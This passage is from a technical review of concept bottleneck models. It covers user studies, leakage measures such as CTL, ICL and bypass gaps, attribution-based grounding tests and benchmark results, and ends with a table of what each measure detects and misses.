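*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) later reported a much larger test, with 705 participants across two studies. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. Each model had only six concepts. The table shows how often participants were right.

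| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, participants who saw concepts did significantly better than those without any help, but not significantly better overall than those who saw only the model's answer. The concepts did help with emails the model had misclassified. Participants who saw fixed concepts were right on 68% of these emails, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

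Participants changed concepts mostly where the model had them wrong, but missed most of the errors. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts for sparrows and 22% for emails, and introduced errors by changing 5% and 9% of the correct ones. Partial correction is therefore normal, even with a list of six concepts.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When they are excluded, accuracy on the sparrows with editable concepts rises to 86%, significantly better than with the model's answer alone (p = 0.049). But the groups being compared are then no longer randomly assigned, and people who chose to edit may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole improvement, since the same exclusion made no difference for emails. They conclude that editable concepts help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people use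 them. Participants who edited concepts also rated the model lower on one of eight questions about trust, on whether it could outperform a novice.

The models in these two studies passed binary concepts to a head trained separately from the encoder, which leaves little room for leakage. The studies therefore do not test Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that a leaky but more accurate model is better for users. Testing it would require giving some participants a model like the 73% hybrid and others one like the 48% CBM.

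## What current models score when the measures are applied together

Most results so far come from studies that applied one or two measures to different selections of models, so a model that showed little leakage in one study might have failed a test used only in another. In November 2026, Alshami and colleagues used CBM-Bench to apply a common set of measures to six models.

### Six models on three datasets

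All six models use the same image-recognition network, and the results are averages over three training runs. The autoregressive CBM and two versions of the stochastic CBM pass hard scores to the head. One stochastic version estimates correlations between concepts separately for each image, while the other uses the same correlations for all images. The other three models are an ordinary CBM with soft scores, a CEM and a minimal CBM, whose training penalises excess information.

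The datasets differ in how much the concept labels reveal about the task. CUB has its usual 112 species-level labels. PartImageNet has 24,067 photographs in 158 classes, with 40 labels for parts such as "quadruped head" and "car side mirror". The version of Pascal-Part used here has 4,737 photographs of single objects in 20 classes, with 89 part labels. The table shows task accuracy, with concept accuracy in brackets.

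| Model | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive CBM (hard) | 72% (96%) | 9% (98%) | 58% (97%) |
| Stochastic CBM, per image (hard) | 73% (96%) | 10% (98%) | 70% (96%) |
| Stochastic CBM, shared (hard) | 73% (96%) | 10% (98%) | 52% (96%) |
| Ordinary CBM (soft) | 70% (95%) | 71% (99%) | 80% (96%) |
| CEM (vectors) | 73% (96%) | 75% (98%) | 81% (96%) |
| Minimal CBM (soft) | 74% (72%) | 72% (98%) | 83% (77%) |
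| Unrestricted network | 73% | 77% | 89% |

The concept accuracies are less impressive than they look, because about 92% of PartImageNet labels and 91% of Pascal-Part labels in the training images are "absent". A network that always answered "absent" would come close to most of these accuracies. The minimal CBM had the best task accuracy on Pascal-Part, but its concept accuracy was 77%, well below what such a network would score.

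### Forty part labels for 158 classes

On CUB, the hard models do as well as the soft ones because the species-level labels determine the species. On PartImageNet, a classifier given the true binary labels reached only about 12% accuracy. The 40 parts belong to 11 kinds of object, such as quadrupeds, birds and cars. If the labels identified only the kind of object, and all classes were equally common, a classifier could get at most one class right per kind, or 11 of 158 (7%). Knowing which parts are visible raises accuracy a little further.

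The hard models score close to the 12% that the labels allow, but the soft models exceed it by about 60 percentage points. Concept errors cannot explain this excess, because the hard models make about as many with no gain in score. The ordinary CBM's head receives only 40 numbers, so the extra information must be in their exact values. The CEM can carry more of this information because it represents each concept with a 16-entry vector. The minimal CBM's penalty was evidently too weak to remove the extra information at the weight used here.

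Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures how much more information about the task a concept's score carries than its label does. It was almost zero for the hard models on every dataset and consistently higher for the soft ones. Raising the weight of the concept loss reduced the soft models' CTL on PartImageNet but hardly changed it on CUB. Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits how much these models leak, though the PartImageNet accuracies show that the limit is not strict.

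A low average CTL can also be misleading when there are many concepts. With 158 equally common classes, the task label has 7.3 bits of entropy. If each of 40 scores had an excess of 0.15 bits, CTL would be only 0.02. If the excess bits did not overlap, they would add up to 6 of the 7.3 bits needed to identify the class.

The hard models also had higher purity, the margin between each label's best-matching score and its second-best, although the formula tends to give higher values for hard scores.

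### Whether scores depend on the named part

Alshami and colleagues used the energy pointing game (EPG) to test which parts of an image a concept score depends on. An attribution method estimates how much each pixel raised the score. EPG is the fraction of this positive attribution that falls inside a hand-drawn mask of the part the concept names, so the best possible result is 1. If the attribution were spread evenly over the image, EPG would equal the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The table gives the range of EPG across the six models for three attribution methods, and the approximate EPG for an even spread.

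| Attribution | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.26–0.40 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53–0.68 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.22–0.29 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Even spread | – | 0.07 | 0.05 |

On Pascal-Part, two of the three methods score barely higher than attribution spread evenly over the image would, even though concept accuracy was mostly 96% or 97%. Scores on CUB are higher, probably because the target is easier. The mask sizes listed for CUB are those of whole birds, so attribution to the head would count as correct for a wing concept.

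Which model scores best also depends on the attribution method. On CUB, the minimal CBM has the lowest score with Grad-CAM and ties for the highest with Input × Gradient. The rank correlation between those two methods was −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. With only six models, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and only one of the nine comparisons reached that level. The EPG results therefore support the claim that grounding is weak, but they don't support a ranking of the models.

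Altering the image avoids the need for an attribution method. *SUB* (2025) provides synthetic images of bird species with one attribute replaced by another. Human annotators identified the new attribute in 94.0% of cases and correctly left out the removed one in 96.8%. The table shows how the CBM-Bench models, trained on CUB, responded to these images.

| Model | Reported the new attribute | Still reported the removed one |
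|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive CBM | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| Stochastic CBM, per image | 33.9% | 47.9% |
| Stochastic CBM, shared | 30.7% | 48.9% |
| Ordinary CBM | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| CEM | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| Minimal CBM | 32.9% | 41.1% |

Every model predicted the removed attribute more often than the one in the picture, as one would expect from a network that identifies the species and then predicts its usual attributes. The best result in *SUB* itself was 45.7%, for a CEM. Both columns matter because a model that always predicted "absent" would never predict a removed attribute. Another model in *SUB* correctly left out the removed attribute 91.6% of the time but detected the new one only 11.2% of the time.

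### Concept deletion and a combined risk score

Alshami and colleagues also tested how many concepts a prediction depends on. For each class, they ranked the concepts by how much the correct class's logit changed when they set a concept's representation to 0. They then deleted the concepts in that order and computed the area under the accuracy curve. A small area means that predictions depend mostly on a few concepts.

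On PartImageNet, the area was 0.502 for the CEM, 0.062 for the ordinary CBM and about 0.01 for the hard models. The CEM therefore spreads its evidence over many vectors. The hard models' result is not very informative, because their accuracy starts at only 9% or 10%. The ordinary CBM's accuracy starts at 71% and falls sharply after a few deletions, so it depends heavily on a few scores. Those scores must contain hidden information about the class, so a small area doesn't show that the head uses the concepts' meanings. Deletion also has different effects in different models, because setting a hard score to 0 marks the concept as absent, while setting a CEM's representation to 0 produces a vector that the head may never have received in training.

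CBM-Bench combines three of its measures into an "intervention risk":

IR = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and Alshami and colleagues weight the terms equally as a transparent default. They describe the score as a heuristic that doesn't replace its components. But sharing a range doesn't make the terms comparable. Switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM lowers the CEM's risk on CUB by 0.27 without changing the model. The highest attainable purity also depends on the labels, so a perfect model can have a high risk on a dataset with rare concepts.

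The score has not been checked against actual interventions either. By this score, the hard models are less risky than the soft ones on PartImageNet, yet correcting every concept could hardly raise the hard models' accuracy above 12%. Reporting the three terms separately, with an intervention curve, would be more informative.

### Near-zero leakage in a model that bypasses its concepts

It is usually hard to tell why a model fails on a real dataset, because nobody knows the true rule connecting concepts to the task. *Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark from June 2026, instead uses pictures of cartoon robots. The researchers chose the rule that sorts the robots into two types based on body parts such as feet and knees. In the main test, the training robots had only six of the ten foot shapes, and the concept list named only those six, so 40% of the test robots had a foot shape that wasn't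 on the list.

The energy-based CBM (ECBM) in this benchmark had a CTL close to zero because it bypasses its concepts, and its interconcept leakage (ICL) was also 0. It starts using the concepts only after a user corrects one. Removing concept learning from its training raised its accuracy before corrections by 8 points. When the concept labels came from CLIP instead of people, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered the ECBM's accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%.

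The researchers also ran a test that needs no concept labels. They intervened by replacing the model's prediction for each selected concept with the same prediction rounded to "present" or "absent". The model's answer for each concept stays the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the replacement itself. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots that received interventions.

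| Model | Human labels: own answers | Human labels: true labels | CLIP labels: own answers | CLIP labels: true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM (label-free for CLIP labels) | 0.0 | +27.7 | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| CEM | −18.0 | +9.3 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | −17.7 | −6.7 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| ECBM | −6.0 | +3.5 | −44.5 | −43.2 |

("Human labels" here stands for labels taken from the robots' known body parts, as careful annotators would assign them.)

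With these labels, the ordinary CBM lost no accuracy, which suggests that its head already received rounded values. In the models that used CLIP labels, true labels reduced accuracy about as much as the models' own answers did. The researchers conclude that these models relied on leaked information that any intervention destroys. Some of the loss may also come from replacement values unlike those in training. True labels raised the CEM's accuracy by only 9.3 points, but this left it 27.3 points higher than with the model's own rounded answers, so the truth of the labels mattered more than an ordinary intervention curve would suggest.

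The same contrast appeared with photographs of 25 CUB species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% in a CBM with human-annotated concepts, but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% in a label-free CBM. Park also found that using true concept labels sharply reduced a label-free CBM's accuracy.

The robot results also show that a network can contain information that its head cannot use. On test robots with unlisted foot shapes, a classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for such robots told pointed feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the vectors for familiar robots reached only 30% to 90%, depending on the training run. The CEM's head had also learned only from familiar robots, so it made little use of the information.

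### Where accuracy on CUB comes from

In their October 2026 audit, Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the concept scores shown to a user can account for a model's predictions on CUB. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from those scores alone. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus the probe's.

| Concept labels | Model | Own accuracy | Probe accuracy | Bypass gap (points) |
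|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Species-level | Joint CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Individual photographs | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
| Individual photographs | Joint CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

A joint CBM's head receives only the concept scores, so its 3.6-point gap must come from differences between the head and the probe. The CEM's 7.2-point gap is therefore only modest evidence of a bypass. Its 15.3-point gap with labels for individual photographs is much stronger evidence, especially since a probe on the CEM's vectors reached 68.6%. The joint CBM has no bypass, but its scores still predict the species far more accurately than the labels themselves, from which the best classifier achieved 37.5%.

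To learn how this information enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each score could depend on. With species-level labels, a probe identified 72% of species when the scores could depend on the whole image. This fell to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, 32% with 17 and 16% with 9. Concept accuracy also fell, from 96% to 76%, so the smallest patches removed legitimate information too. Adding the task loss to the 33-pixel model raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

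Even with small patches, concept scores often depended on the wrong part of the bird. In the 33-pixel model with species-level labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Many body, wing and tail concepts depended on the head instead. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head, 46% for the body, 8% for tails and 4% for legs. Blurring the named part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, even though its concept scores hardly moved, so a user could not tell from those scores why the prediction had changed.

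### Random words as concepts

Many recent CBMs avoid human annotation by training a linear layer to reproduce a vision-language model's similarity scores between images and concept names. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out the flaw that a linear concept layer followed by a linear head is equivalent to a single linear step. If the concept layer multiplies the image vector by a matrix W_c and the head multiplies the result by W_f, the prediction is W_f·W_c times the image vector. The head can therefore recover the whole image vector if there are enough independent concepts, whatever they are called. For example, if the image vector is (a, b) and the two concept scores are a + b and a − b, half their sum is a and half their difference is b.

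Tapli and colleagues found that a concept-based model was more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, even when its "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. When they added a nonlinear step to the concept layer, accuracy with meaningless concepts fell by roughly 25 points, so the choice of concepts mattered. But the model had reached about 85% with relevant concepts, which implies that it still reached about 60% with meaningless ones, when chance is 1%. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of leakage in these models.

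They also propose checking a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 most similar concepts, convert the similarities to probabilities and compute the entropy. A low value means a few concepts stand out. The maximum is ln 100 = 4.61 nats. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law terms 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On CUB, the gap between human-chosen attributes (4.31) and Roman law terms (4.49) was much smaller. The score can identify an irrelevant list, but it cannot detect leakage because it doesn't involve the trained CBM.

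### Detection errors and leakage in models of images and text

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (March 2026) tests whether poorly detected concepts leak more. The researchers trained a joint CBM to sort news articles with pictures into four categories using 195 concepts, then divided the concepts into three groups by detection error. The group with the largest errors had significantly higher CTL than the other two. CTL and ICL were also strongly correlated.

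Both results make sense if scores drift towards the task label during training. Early on, the score for "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and technology, although none of these topics has much to do with athletics. Such a score measures its concept poorly and contains information about the article's category. Two scores that contain information about the category also share information with each other, which raises ICL.

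The pattern holds less well between models. The table compares four models on the news articles and on 15 CUB species with generated descriptions. Detection error is the root mean square error of the concept scores.

| Model | News: accuracy | News: error | News: CTL | Birds: accuracy | Birds: error | Birds: CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.045 | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.121 | 0.032 |
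| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 1.806 | 0.388 | 69.8% | 1.404 | 0.063 |
| CBM with a temporary residual channel | 98.3% | 0.296 | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.221 | 0.029 |
| CBM with a CTL penalty and flexible head | 97.7% | 0.079 | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.200 | 0.026 |

The independent CBM had the smallest detection error on both datasets, but the penalised model had lower CTL. The label-free model's very large errors may be partly due to a difference in scale, because it is trained to produce scores with the right pattern across images, not the right values.

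Low CTL is also unsurprising in a model trained with a penalty on CTL, so the researchers' other tests are more informative. Averaged over both types of head, the penalty cut CTL on the news data from 0.279 to 0.075 and also reduced ICL, which it did not target. Replacing the linear head with one that learns a separate curve for each concept halved the detection error and lowered CTL from 0.208 to 0.145. This supports Parisini and colleagues' finding that an overly simple head encourages leakage. The penalised model was the only one whose accuracy rose consistently as the researchers corrected more concepts.

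### What each measure detects, misses and needs

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, F1, AUC | Scores that disagree with their labels | Extra information; evidence from the wrong part | Concept labels |
| Concept alignment score | Concept information missing from a vector | Extra information | Concept labels and clustering |
| Oracle impurity score | A representation that predicts other concepts better than its label does | Fine codes; codes spread over several representations | Concept labels and many small networks |
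| Purity | Labels that match several scores about equally well | Differences between models when labels are rare or nearly identical | Concept labels and entropy estimates |
| CTL | A score with more task information than its label | Codes spread over several scores; whether the head uses the information | Concept and task labels; an information estimator |
| ICL | Two scores that share more information than their labels do | Task information that only one score contains | Concept labels and an information estimator |
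| Conditional leakage | Task information that all the scores add to all the labels | Any leakage when the labels determine the task | Concept and task labels; an estimator for many variables |
| Correcting concepts with true labels | A head that depends on information the correction removes | Leakage that survives correction | Concept and task labels |
| Replacing concepts with the model's own rounded answers | Dependence on exact values or on a second path | Extra information that survives rounding | Task labels |
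| Random concepts from other images | Predictions that ignore the concepts | Whether a concept has the right effect | Task labels |
| Training on shuffled labels or meaningless names | A design that works without meaningful concepts | Leakage in a particular trained model | Retraining |
| Completeness | Task information missing from the concept list | How much the head uses the residual channel | Concept and task labels; a trained channel |
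| Sidechannel independence score | Answers that depend on the residual channel | Leakage within the concept scores | Only unlabelled inputs |
| Bypass gap | Task information outside the visible scores | Task information hidden in those scores | Task labels and a probe |
| EPG | Attribution outside the named part | Reliable differences between models | Part masks and an attribution method |
| Attribute swaps and blurred parts | Scores that do not respond to the named part | Whether the head uses the score | Edited images or part locations |
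| Concept deletion | Predictions spread over many concepts | Whether the concepts mean what their names say | Task labels |
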